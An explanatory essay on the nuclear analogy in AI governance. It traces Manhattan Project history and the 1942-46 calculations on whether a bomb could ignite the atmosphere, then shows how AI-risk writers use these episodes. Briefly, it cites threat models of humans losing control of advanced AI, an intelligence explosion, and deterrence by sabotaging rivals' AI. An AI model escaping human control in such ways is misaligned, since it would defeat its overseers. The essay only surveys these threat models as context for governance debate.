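# Nuclear weapons as a model for governing advanced AI

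## The nuclear history behind the comparison

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a nuclear analogy is an argument that draws a lesson from the history or governance of nuclear technology. Some people who use these analogies want the United States to build advanced AI in one crash programme, as it built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Others want treaties and inspectors for AI, because the world eventually set up both for uranium and plutonium. Nearly all these arguments rely on the same period of history, roughly 1938 to 1970, and on a small amount of physics.

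### Fission, fusion and the chain reaction

Fission happens when a neutron strikes a heavy atomic nucleus and splits it into smaller pieces, releasing some of its energy. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered it in uranium in December 1938, and the physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch had the basic theory within weeks. Ord (2022) points out in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that Enrico Fermi's team had been splitting uranium in the laboratory since 1934 without knowing it. They thought they were making new, heavier elements, and Fermi won a Nobel Prize for this supposed achievement.

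A single fission releases far too little energy for a bomb. Ord estimates that it must be scaled up by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which a chain reaction can do. When a uranium nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, each of which can split another nucleus. If every fission sets off two more, the number of fissions reaches about 10²⁴ after 80 doublings, roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium. This takes about a millionth of a second. Because some neutrons escape through the surface, the reaction sustains itself only if the material reaches a minimum size, called the critical mass. A bomb keeps its material below that threshold until firing, then brings it together very fast.

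The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard thought of the neutron chain reaction in 1933, five years before the discovery of fission, the process that could drive one. He kept the idea secret because he saw its military use. Once news of fission spread, the idea was easy enough that Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer reached it independently within about a week.

In fusion, the opposite process, light nuclei such as those of hydrogen join to form a heavier one, which also releases energy. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so fusion on any significant scale needs temperatures of millions of degrees, which exist inside stars and, for an instant, inside a fission explosion. The bombs of 1945 used only fission, while the hydrogen bombs of the 1950s used a fission explosion to set off fusion. Fusion comes up in the AI debate mostly because of a worry about what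 is usually called atmospheric ignition. In 1942, physicists on the American bomb project asked whether the heat of a bomb might start a fusion reaction that would spread through the air.

### Why the material was the hard part

Fissile material is uranium or plutonium that can sustain the chain reaction of a bomb, and it cannot be mined in usable form. Natural uranium is mainly a mixture of two isotopes, which are versions of the same element with nuclei of slightly different weight. Only 0.7% is uranium-235, the kind a bomb needs, and almost all the rest is uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosive reaction. The two are chemically identical, so engineers could not separate them by chemical methods and had to use the small difference in weight. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, one plant pushed a uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times, because the lighter molecules cross only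 slightly more readily. Another plant sent beams of uranium through magnetic fields, where the lighter atoms curve more sharply. Each uranium bomb took about ten tonnes of natural uranium, which contain some 70 kilograms of uranium-235.

Ord attributes about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, to this separation work. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bombs, accounted for 4%.

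Plutonium was cheaper to produce than bomb-grade uranium, but much harder to make into a bomb. Inside a nuclear reactor, which runs a slow, controlled chain reaction, uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can separate the two by ordinary, though dangerously radioactive, chemistry. The plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State took 20% of the budget. But reactor plutonium always contains some plutonium-240, an impurity that tends to start the chain reaction too early and make the bomb fizzle. A uranium bomb can work like a gun, firing one piece of uranium at another down a barrel, but this is too slow for plutonium. The designers had to use implosion, in which shaped explosives surround a ball of plutonium and crush it from every side at once. Ord doubts that they would have managed this in time without John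 von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky.

Building the bomb was hard in two ways, which Ord calls insight and grind. Implosion took insight, while enriching uranium was mostly grind, on such a scale that many scientists at first doubted a bomb was practical. In June 1944 the project employed a little over 125,000 people, almost one in every thousand people in the United States. The whole American programme cost $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 money, and around two-thirds of that went on building the plants. These figures understate the role of the physics, because great scientists cost little to hire but no government could find many more of them during the war.

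Some of the wartime work of enriching uranium was avoidable. Teams in the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on centrifuges, which separate isotopes by spinning them. After the war, small American and Soviet groups got centrifuges working with fairly minor changes, and they were about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Enriched uranium became easier to make but remained difficult. A government without enriched uranium or plutonium could not build a bomb, however good its physicists were, so nuclear controls have concentrated on those materials ever since.

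### From the first bombs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Germany started first, setting up a secret project straight after its officials held a secret meeting on fission in April 1939. That August, a letter from Albert Einstein and Szilard won President Franklin Roosevelt's support for American work, but the work languished in a badly run committee for three years, with total spending of only about $15 million. In September 1942 the project got top wartime priority and a new head, Leslie Groves of the US Army. The name "Manhattan Project" usually refers to the three years that followed, when spending rose more than a hundredfold.

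On 16 July 1945, six and a half years after Hahn's discovery, the project exploded a plutonium bomb in the New Mexico desert, in a test that Oppenheimer had named Trinity. On 6 August an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima, and on 9 August another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki. The two bombs killed at least 100,000 people.

The United States now had a monopoly, and its officials briefly but seriously discussed giving it up. In March 1946 a government committee produced the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which proposed that an international authority own all dangerous nuclear activities. In June the United States put a revised version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed. The Soviet Union had been working on its own bomb throughout, with much help from spies inside the Manhattan Project, and it tested one on 29 August 1949. Over the next two decades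 both countries built arsenals so large that either could destroy the other even after a first strike. Strategists called this mutual assured destruction.

International control came back in a more modest form. In 1953 President Dwight Eisenhower presented the United Nations with a plan called "Atoms for Peace", under which countries could have nuclear technology for peaceful purposes if they agreed not to use it for military ones. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) followed in 1957. It promotes peaceful nuclear use and runs safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspections to check that nobody diverts material to weapons. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force in 1970. It recognises five states as nuclear powers (nine have nuclear weapons today) and commits its other members not to acquire the bomb.

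### The AI side, and who makes the comparison

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Superintelligence, which does not yet exist, is AI that would far surpass humans at nearly every intellectual task. Compute is the computing power used to train or run an AI system, and it comes mainly from specialised chips. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who has them can copy them like any other file.

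In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) mentions comparisons of AI to electricity, the Industrial Revolution and contact with extraterrestrials, and cites a count of at least fifty more. She thinks the nuclear comparison is now more widely used than any of them and calls it "ubiquitous". Public statements from the past two years support this claim, and she has no reason to exaggerate it, since she thinks the comparison is harming American policy.

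The heads of the leading AI laboratories often use the nuclear comparison. On 19 February 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a summit in New Delhi that the world "urgently" needs to regulate AI and suggested a coordinating body similar to the IAEA, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OpenAI's Altman Says World 'Urgently' Needs AI Regulation* (2026). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has held up the same agency as a guiding example, according to AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. In January 2026, when Washington was about to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, Dario Amodei of Anthropic likened this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Digi24's *Bomba atomică nu este un model pentru guvernarea IA*, a Romanian summary of a critical article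 in Foreign Affairs, reports that Amodei also recommends Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* to his employees and has compared himself to Szilard.

American officials tend to prefer the comparison with the Manhattan Project. In its 2024 report, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme on that model to reach advanced AI first. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons quotes both. The CIA director, John Ratcliffe, has instead drawn a comparison with the IAEA, as Digi24 notes.

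Outside Washington, people who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly talk about control. The National's *'Minimise catastrophes'* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Yvette Cooper, then the British foreign secretary, drew a parallel between AI and the nuclear safety efforts that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki. In September, a candidate to lead the United Nations called for AI regulation similar to that of nuclear weapons, according to Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026).

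Safety researchers made the comparison earlier. In 2023 some of the leading scientists in machine learning signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) describes proposals from the same period for AI versions of the IAEA and the American nuclear power regulator. The borrowing has since grown more specific. Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, wants AI companies to calculate the probability that humans lose control of a highly advanced AI. He calls it the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton, one of the physicists who considered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. Haydn Belfield, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, has proposed an agreement modelled on the NPT. In March 2026 the Federation of American Scientists, founded by veterans of the Manhattan Project, published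 the results of a meeting of experts on what the nuclear age can teach about AI (FAS, 2026).

Many academics have since drawn the comparison too. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 scholarly works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. They include a 2025 strategy paper by Dan Hendrycks and co-authors, which adapts nuclear deterrence to rivalry over superintelligence, and "Chips for Peace", a 2024 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe.

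All this shows only that the comparison is popular among people who worry about catastrophe or national security. Governments have based much of their actual rule-making on other models. Hatz observes that the European Union's AI Act and the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, draw on traditions such as product safety law.

It is also striking how little the people who make the comparison agree on what follows from it. Wright invokes the bomb to describe a race that he wants America to win, and Altman invokes the agency that came twelve years after the bomb to argue for oversight. Anyone who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons still has to ask which part of nuclear history the speaker has in mind. The main candidates, with the AI proposal that goes with each, are these:

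| Nuclear precedent | AI proposal |
|---|---|
| Calculations of the risk of atmospheric ignition (1942–46) | A calculated probability of losing control of advanced AI (the Compton constant) |
| Manhattan Project (1942–45) | A government-backed programme to reach advanced AI first |
| Acheson-Lilienthal Report and Baruch Plan (1946) | International control of the most dangerous AI development |
| Atoms for Peace (1953) | "Chips for Peace": shared benefits for states that accept safety rules |
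| IAEA (1957) | An international agency that inspects AI development |
| NPT (1970) | A treaty that reserves powerful chips for states with adequate regulation at home |
| Control of fissile material | Control of advanced AI chips |
| Licensing of nuclear power plants | A national regulator for frontier AI |
| Mutual assured destruction | Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM): deterrence by the threat of sabotage |

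## How physicists worked out whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group of physicists at the University of California, Berkeley, to think about how an atomic bomb might work. Los Alamos did not exist yet, and nobody had run a nuclear reactor. Edward Teller, one of the group, was already more interested in fusion than in fission. He hoped the heat of a fission bomb could set off a far bigger explosion in a vessel of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. This idea eventually led to the hydrogen bomb, but it also raised the worry that if a fission bomb could ignite deuterium, it might ignite the air too.

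### What the participants remembered

The fullest first-hand account comes from Hans Bethe, who had worked out how fusion powers the stars and later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos. He told the story to John Horgan in 1991, and *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* includes the transcript. As Bethe remembered it, there were about eight physicists at Berkeley. Teller came into the office one day and pointed out that two nitrogen nuclei could collide and turn into oxygen and carbon, releasing a lot of energy. Oppenheimer called this "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether two nitrogen nuclei could get close enough to react, and found it "just incredibly unlikely". Teller soon agreed, and so did Oppenheimer when he got back.

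Compton gave a different account in his 1956 memoir, *Atomic Quest*. He was on holiday at a lake in Michigan when Oppenheimer arrived by train, and they talked by the water, where nobody could overhear. In his version, the danger included the hydrogen in the oceans as well as the nitrogen in the air. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), Compton recalled that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed further experiments to confirm that no such runaway reaction could happen.

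Later writers disagree about the date. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* dates the trip to July 1943, with Oppenheimer travelling from Los Alamos. Wiescher and Langanke say he left Berkeley in the summer of 1942, which is much more likely, since Bethe also placed the trip in 1942, in the middle of the Berkeley discussions.

The disagreement between Bethe and Compton matters more, because it concerns how long anyone took the danger seriously. Bethe thought the matter was closed within days. In a 1982 interview that Nautilus quotes, he said he "didn't believe it from the first minute" and would not have bothered going to Michigan. It stayed open for Compton, Bethe said, because Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or the better ones that followed, so the fear went on "spooking in his mind".

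Both men were recalling events from long before, and Bethe, who had spent years rebutting the story, had some reason to make it sound sillier than it had seemed in 1942. But Bethe did the calculation and Compton didn't, so he is the better witness on what the physics showed. His account is less reliable on how much certainty was justified at the time. Wiescher and Langanke point out that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so Bethe's estimate relied on theory alone.

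### Where "three in a million" comes from

Few people outside the project knew about this until 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the key passages. In Buck's account, Compton said it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind. She also reports that he would have stopped the project if the calculated chance of vaporising the earth had been above about three in a million, and that it was slightly lower. The name of Tegmark's Compton constant refers to this story.

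Buck wrote that Compton had set a limit on the probability and that the calculated value was just under it. People who repeat the figure often mention only the calculated value. Some also change the number. Horgan gives it as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's figure.

There are good reasons to doubt the calculated probability. Nautilus notes that many of the remarks Buck attributes to Compton match his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which raises doubts about how much of the interview took place as she described it. Buck had no scientific training, and Bethe believed that she had completely misunderstood Compton. No known wartime calculation produces odds of any kind. The physicists compared the rates at which hot air would gain and lose energy. To turn that comparison into a probability, somebody would have had to estimate the chance that the physics was wrong, and there is no sign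 that anyone did. Whether Compton did set a limit of three in a million is a separate question from whether he was right to accept a risk of that size.

In 1975, Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, repeated the figure in "The Ultimate Catastrophe", an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might ignite all the nitrogen in the atmosphere and all the hydrogen in the oceans. Bethe replied in 1976 that there had never been any such probability: "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." He also opposed nuclear war, but saw no need to add a false reason to the many good reasons for opposing it.

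The American government also asked the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory to look into Dudley's warning. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, replied in a classified letter, quoted by Inside Science, that "extremely conservative calculations" had shown ignition of air or sea to be "completely impossible". He declined to clear up Dudley's confusion about "aether energy". Dudley then raised the possibility of igniting hydrogen in the ocean. The *Bulletin*'s editor ended the correspondence, joking that another reply from Bethe might set off a chain reaction the magazine could not contain. He added that ordinary hydrogen fuses only at temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

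### What they knew before the first test

*Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, dates from 1946, after the Trinity test and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The Institute of Physics, Polish Academy of Sciences, dates it to April, while other references give 14 August. It is the report people usually have in mind when they repeat the common story that a formal safety report cleared Trinity in advance. Hot Air's *The fear that a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere* (2019), for example, dates a study by Teller and Konopinski to six months before the test.

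The public record of earlier calculations is thin. Bethe made his calculations in 1942. He told Horgan that Teller later put Konopinski on the problem at Los Alamos, and that Konopinski wrote "one or two very good papers" on it. Historians have found references to an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, but no public copy. David Hawkins, the project's official historian, wrote in 1947 that at any temperature the air would lose energy faster than fusion supplied it, "by a reasonable factor". This is also the main result of LA-602, so the wartime argument was probably similar.

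In October 1945, Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi that the risk of igniting the air had been greater at the first test in July than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts in July. He was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so it suited him to place the uncertainty in the past, but he was right that they had been extrapolating.

By the morning of the test, 16 July 1945, the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere had become a joke. Fermi offered to take bets on it to relieve the tension, and Bethe thought a few people accepted. Bethe, who was there, said that Fermi did not believe in the danger, though retellings sometimes treat the bets as evidence that the scientists did. Bethe himself worried that morning that the initiator, which supplies the first neutrons, would fail and the bomb would fizzle. But James Conant,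 one of the project's senior administrators, found the flash so much bigger and longer than he had expected that for a moment he thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

### Bethe's public argument

The worry came back in early 1946, when the US Navy was planning to explode atomic bombs at sea, one of them under water. Percy Bridgman, a Nobel laureate who studied matter at high pressure, wrote to Bethe that he saw only a very weak case for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics.

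That March, Bethe (1946) publicly explained why neither air nor water would ignite, using an argument that needs very little mathematics. A bomb contains a great deal of inert material that must also heat up, so the air or water just outside reaches only about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and fusion reactions slow down drastically as the temperature falls. Even in the Sun, carbon reacting with hydrogen would take several million years to run out, which Bethe estimated was at least 10¹⁴ times too slow for an explosion.

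Fusion is slow, but it is enough to keep a star hot because the star is so large and opaque that its radiation takes an extremely long time to escape. A small ball of hot water or air loses its radiation almost at once. Bethe estimated that at 20 million degrees, the most likely reactions would release energy at least 10²⁶ times too slowly to replace this loss.

He was very confident, but he wrote that a detailed study of an improved bomb's particular features would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested it.

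### The ignition condition

Bethe had argued from the temperatures that real bombs produce. In LA-602, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller asked the harder question of whether air could sustain a fusion reaction at any temperature, however unrealistic. If it couldn't, the size of future bombs would hardly matter.

A fusion reaction can spread through the air only if each newly heated region gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy by radiation. The temperature at which the two rates are equal, if there is one, is the ignition temperature. Fusion engineers still use this test. *Introduction to Fusion Ignition Principles* (2024) gives an ignition temperature of about 4.3 keV, or roughly 50 million degrees, for a mixture of deuterium and tritium, the easiest fuel to ignite. A mixture of hydrogen and boron may have no ignition temperature, because by one standard formula it radiates more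 power than fusion produces at every temperature. The Los Alamos physicists had to show that air has no ignition temperature.

The physicists lacked many of the measurements they needed, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger wherever they were unsure. If air did not burn even under these extreme assumptions, it would certainly not burn under realistic ones.

Like most nuclear physicists, they gave temperatures in units of energy. One MeV (a million electronvolts) corresponds to about 11.6 billion degrees.

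### How fast fusion would heat the air

The reaction they feared most was between two nuclei of nitrogen-14, the main constituent of air. Oxygen, the other large constituent, is much more stable and would yield little. The energy that fusion supplies per second, for each nitrogen nucleus present, is

**H = ½ · N · ⟨σv⟩ · Q**

where

- N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹;
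- σ is the cross-section, the effective target area that one nucleus presents to another;
- v is the speed at which the two nuclei approach each other, and the angle brackets mean an average over all the speeds found at a given temperature;
- Q is the energy released by one reaction;
- the ½ is there because each reaction uses up two nuclei.

The physicists had to guess two of these numbers, and both times they guessed high. Two nitrogen nuclei can combine in several ways. One of the most energetic reactions produces magnesium and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus) and releases 17.7 MeV, so they assumed that every reaction released that much. The reaction Teller had described at Berkeley, which makes carbon and oxygen, releases only about 10 MeV.

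They took σ to be about 2 barns (a barn is 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres), which is the area of the target when two nitrogen nuclei touch. Using this value as the cross-section assumes that every pair of nuclei that meets will fuse, and it ignores the electrical repulsion between them. In a second, less extreme version, they used the full 2 barns only for nuclei with enough energy to overcome the repulsion. Slower nuclei could still fuse by quantum tunnelling, but the odds of that fall very steeply as the energy drops, according to a rule George Gamow had worked out some years before.

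In the extreme version, the average of σv is 2 barns × 4√(T/πM), where T is the temperature of the nuclei and M the mass of one nitrogen nucleus. Putting in the numbers gives

**H = 0.42 √T MeV per microsecond**

with T in MeV. At 10 MeV, each nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV every microsecond.

The physicists also checked whether other reactions could add to this. Hydrogen is scarce in air, but an explosion at sea might throw up huge clouds of steam, so they considered hydrogen nuclei striking nitrogen, as well as fragments of one nitrogen reaction striking further nitrogen nuclei. Both cross-sections were smaller than the 2 barns they had already assumed, and they concluded that neither reaction would add much.

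### How fast radiation would cool it

At these temperatures atoms come apart into bare nuclei and free electrons. When an electron swerves past a nucleus it gives off X-rays, which physicists call bremsstrahlung, German for "braking radiation". Because air is transparent to these rays, they carry their energy away. In the standard textbook form, and counting only nitrogen, the loss per second for each nitrogen nucleus is

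**L = 7 · N · φ · ⟨u(E + mc²)⟩**

Here 7 is the number of electrons per nitrogen nucleus, and N is the same density as before. The cross-section for giving off radiation is φ, which grows with the square of the charge on the nucleus. For each electron, u is its speed, E is its kinetic energy, and mc² is the energy equivalent of its mass, 0.511 MeV. The average is over the electrons' speeds.

This formula gives one reason air is such a bad fuel. A nitrogen nucleus has seven times the charge of a hydrogen nucleus, so an electron passing it radiates about 49 times as strongly, and nitrogen has seven electrons per nucleus to hydrogen's one.

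The electrons are cooler than the nuclei, which reduces the margin of safety because cooler electrons radiate less energy. The physicists assumed that all the fusion energy goes first to the nuclei, because heavy particles share energy more easily with each other than with light ones. The electrons then gain energy from the nuclei and radiate it away, and their temperature settles where they lose energy as fast as they gain it.

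The authors concluded that a very large fireball would not keep itself hot by trapping X-rays, because space itself can hold an enormous amount of radiation. Filling a large volume with X-rays at the fireball's temperature would take many orders of magnitude more energy than the nitrogen in it could supply.

### The safety factor

The safety factor is the ratio of energy loss to fusion heating, L/H. Above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it, and the reaction stops. At lower temperatures, when the repulsion between nuclei is taken into account, the factor is in the thousands or far higher. It falls as the temperature rises, because more nuclei have enough energy to fuse, and reaches about 1.6 just above 10 MeV. Since the heating there is about 1.3 MeV per microsecond, the loss must be about 2.1 MeV per microsecond.

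The authors found this disquieting, and 1.6 does look like a frighteningly thin margin when all life on earth is at stake. But the 1.6 in LA-602 applies at a temperature of 10 MeV and does not describe the Trinity bomb or any other. That temperature is about 116 billion degrees, some 100,000 times hotter than the million degrees that Bethe expected in the air around an explosion. His factor of 10²⁶ is also a margin against ignition, but at a temperature much nearer to what a bomb can produce. The 1.6 also rests on deliberately pessimistic assumptions. If the true cross-section were half the assumed one, the factor would be 3.2.

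### How big a bomb it would take

The thin margin would matter only if a bomb heated a large enough volume of air to 10 MeV. If the volume were too small, the alpha particles that carry the fusion energy would escape before they could heat the air. The physicists estimated that an alpha particle would travel about 57 metres through the hot air, so they took a sphere of that radius as the smallest dangerous volume.

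1. A sphere with a radius of 57 metres has a volume of about 780,000 cubic metres. It contains some 4 × 10³¹ nuclei and 3 × 10³² electrons.
2. At a temperature T, a nucleus has an average energy of 1.5 T. At 10 MeV that makes 15 MeV each, or 6 × 10³² MeV for all the nuclei.
3. The electrons are much cooler. At about 1 MeV each they add another 3 × 10³² MeV, for a total of 9 × 10³² MeV.
4. In the introductory lectures for new arrivals at Los Alamos in 1943, Serber and Condon put the energy of one fission at about 170 MeV. A kilogram of uranium-235 contains 2.6 × 10²⁴ nuclei, so complete fission of a kilogram yields 4.4 × 10²⁶ MeV.
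5. Dividing the total by this yield gives about two million kilograms.

So somebody would have to fission every nucleus in about 2,000 tonnes of uranium and put all the energy into that one ball of air. The authors' own total was of the same order. The energy equals that of about 1.7 million Trinity explosions, or nearly 700 explosions of the Soviet Tsar Bomba of 1961, the largest bomb ever tested.

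The authors estimated that at most 1% of a real fission bomb's energy could heat the air in the required way, so the bomb would have to be at least a hundred times larger. Their abstract mentions bombs "greater than 1,000 cubic meters", meaning the volume of the bomb, not of the air. The figure is plausible because 2,000 tonnes of uranium fill about 100 cubic metres, and at 1% efficiency the bomb would need about 10,000 cubic metres. The authors also warned that a deuterium bomb might be more dangerous than a fission bomb, because less of its energy turns into radiation inside the bomb.

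The authors addressed a weak point in the argument from size. If the nitrogen makes carbon and oxygen instead of magnesium and an alpha particle, the heavier fragments have more charge and stop sooner, so a sphere with a radius of only about 7 metres might be enough. Its volume is about 540 times smaller, and at perfect efficiency it could be heated by a bomb in the range of 60 megatons, not much bigger than the Tsar Bomba. In this case, the safety has to come mainly from the other half of the argument. This reaction releases only about 10 MeV instead of 17.7, so the heating is weaker and the lowest safety factor rises from 1.6 to about 2.7.

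### Compton scattering, and what remained uncertain

If a region of air did start to burn, the X-rays would have to travel further to escape as the region grew, and more of them would collide with hot electrons on the way. These collisions help to rule out ignition because the electron usually passes energy to the X-ray. Compton, who worried most about ignition, had won his Nobel Prize for the reverse effect, in which the X-ray loses energy to the electron.

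Each collision cools the electrons further, so the total loss grows with the size of the fire. An X-ray travels some tens of metres through air between such collisions, and the physicists calculated that the effect would put the reaction out within a few hundred metres, long before it could spread through the atmosphere, which is many kilometres deep.

The report's last page still leaves open a "distant" chance that some more complicated kind of burning might keep itself going. It adds that even a reaction confined to a few hundred metres could cause a worldwide disaster through ground shock and radioactive contamination. The report concludes that it is "unreasonable to expect" the nitrogen reaction to spread, but that the argument is complex and lacks a satisfactory experimental basis, which makes further work "highly desirable".

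This is hard to reconcile with Bethe's statement thirty years later that there was never any possibility of ignition. He was right about the air, but in 1946 three physicists who had studied the problem in detail, including the one who had raised it, did not call ignition "impossible" in their conclusion, although their abstract does use the word for very large bombs. They were more careful about the limits of their knowledge than most later writers on either side.

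### What later physics found

Wiescher and Langanke describe the further work, for which Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator in the early 1950s to measure how readily nitrogen, oxygen and similar nuclei fuse. For security reasons, nobody directly told the experimenters why the government wanted the measurements. The measured cross-sections were lower than the one Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had assumed, so the true safety factor is higher than the one they calculated.

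Wiescher and Langanke also argue that the fear persisted throughout the American testing programme, as yields grew from Trinity's 20 kilotons to 20 megatons and some tests moved under water. The accelerator is fairly good evidence that some people were still worried, although the Oak Ridge measurements also helped Teller to design the hydrogen bomb. There is little other evidence of worry after 1946. Designers soon found that even pure deuterium is hard to ignite with a fission bomb, which made an accidental ignition of the air seem much less likely. Even the Tsar Bomba, at 50 megatons, did not ignite the atmosphere.

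The most complete answer came in 1979, after Dudley had called for a new calculation on modern computers. Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of Livermore concluded that a nuclear detonation could not spread through the atmosphere or the oceans under any circumstances. They also calculated that igniting the oceans would require about 20 times as much deuterium as the water contains and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

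## What the ignition story is used to show about AI

People who write about AI draw different lessons from the summer of 1942, when physicists calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Some admire the physicists for stopping to calculate, and complain that AI developers can't do the same. Toby Ord thinks the physicists risked humanity on a calculation that might have been wrong. Sceptics point out that no bomb could have ignited the air, and suspect that the dangers people now see in AI don't exist either.

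### The physicists did the calculation

The argument that flatters the physicists goes roughly like this:

1. When Teller described a way the bomb might destroy the world, his colleagues worked out whether it could happen, long before anyone had a bomb to test.
2. They could do this because they had a good theory of how hot matter gains and loses energy.
3. AI developers also describe ways their work might end in catastrophe, but they have no theory from which to calculate the danger.
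4. So they should not build the most dangerous systems until they have one.

An online essay, *Security Mindset in the Manhattan Project*, defends the physicists' conduct. "Security mindset" is a computer security term for the habit of thinking about how a system could fail, as Teller did when he wondered what else the heat of a bomb might set off. The essay acknowledges that people must sometimes act under uncertainty, but it calls the physicists' care admirable, especially in a wartime race, and argues that not checking would have been worse than irresponsible. Jacob Stern opened a 2023 essay in The Atlantic with the same episode, as an analogy for the present moment in AI or perhaps a contrast to it.

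The physicists did check, and more than once, so the argument mostly depends on whether AI really lacks a comparable theory.

### Chicago Pile-1

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone if companies build it with anything like current methods, use a different wartime experiment to explain what is missing. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes the first nuclear reactor, which Fermi's team built in 1942 in a rackets court under the stands of a University of Chicago sports ground. The reactor contained 330 tonnes of graphite, which slows neutrons down, and about 46 tonnes of uranium metal and oxide. High school dropouts waiting for the draft stacked the bricks. The reactor had no containment building, and Compton had avoided asking the university's president for permission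 because he would have had to refuse.

Yudkowsky and Soares think that Chicago survived this because Fermi knew the equations. The important quantity is the multiplication factor, k, which is the average number of neutrons in one generation of the chain reaction for each neutron in the generation before. If k is below 1, every chain dies out. A single stray neutron then leads to a total of

**1 + k + k² + k³ + … = 1/(1 − k)**

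neutrons, which is 10 if k is 0.9 and 100 if k is 0.99. The pile warms up a little and settles at a steady level. If k is above 1, there is no steady level, and the reaction grows until something stops it.

A controllable reactor has to keep k in a narrow band just above 1. Fission releases most of its neutrons at once (prompt neutrons), but about 0.65% emerge seconds or minutes later, as the fragments of the split nuclei decay. While k is between 1 and about 1.0065, the reaction can't grow without these delayed neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for people to control. Above that band, it can grow on the prompt neutrons alone, far too fast for anyone to push a control rod back in.

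On 2 December 1942 Fermi took the pile to a k of 1.0006. He said beforehand that this time the radioactivity would "climb and continue to climb". It doubled about every two minutes for 28 minutes, rising about 16,000-fold, before he shut the pile down. Without delayed neutrons, it would have doubled roughly every second at the same k, assuming a thousandth of a second between neutron generations, which is typical for graphite.

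Yudkowsky and Soares call the 0.65% the margin between a reactor and an explosion. This is slightly misleading because, as they make clear themselves, a runaway pile would have burned or melted rather than exploded like an atomic bomb. But the margin was real, and Fermi knew where it was before he reached it. Their lesson is that "Disaster was avoided by understanding, not by safety theater." Inspectors and rulebooks would have done little good if nobody had understood why the pile heated up. They think AI researchers are very far from understanding AI even a fraction as well.

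AI researchers do have some equations. The best known are scaling laws, curves that researchers fit to past training runs. They predict quite well how a language model's average error in guessing the next word will fall as developers add compute and data. They don't predict which dangerous abilities will appear or how the model will use them.

Fermi's theory connected something he could measure to the event he feared, and gave the value at which it would happen. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compares a coming "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own improvement, to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction". If the comparison holds, AI research should have its own version of k. Yudkowsky and Soares are right on the narrow claim that AI has no theory like Fermi's. A company can estimate how much of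 its research AI does, but nobody has derived the share at which progress would run away. It is also unknown whether anything in AI research would slow the process as delayed neutrons do.

### When testing can replace theory

Developers don't necessarily have to wait for a theory. Engineers ran steam engines for a century before anyone understood thermodynamics, and doctors prescribe drugs that did well in trials even when nobody fully knows how they work. An AI developer can likewise build a slightly stronger model, test it, fix what goes wrong and repeat.

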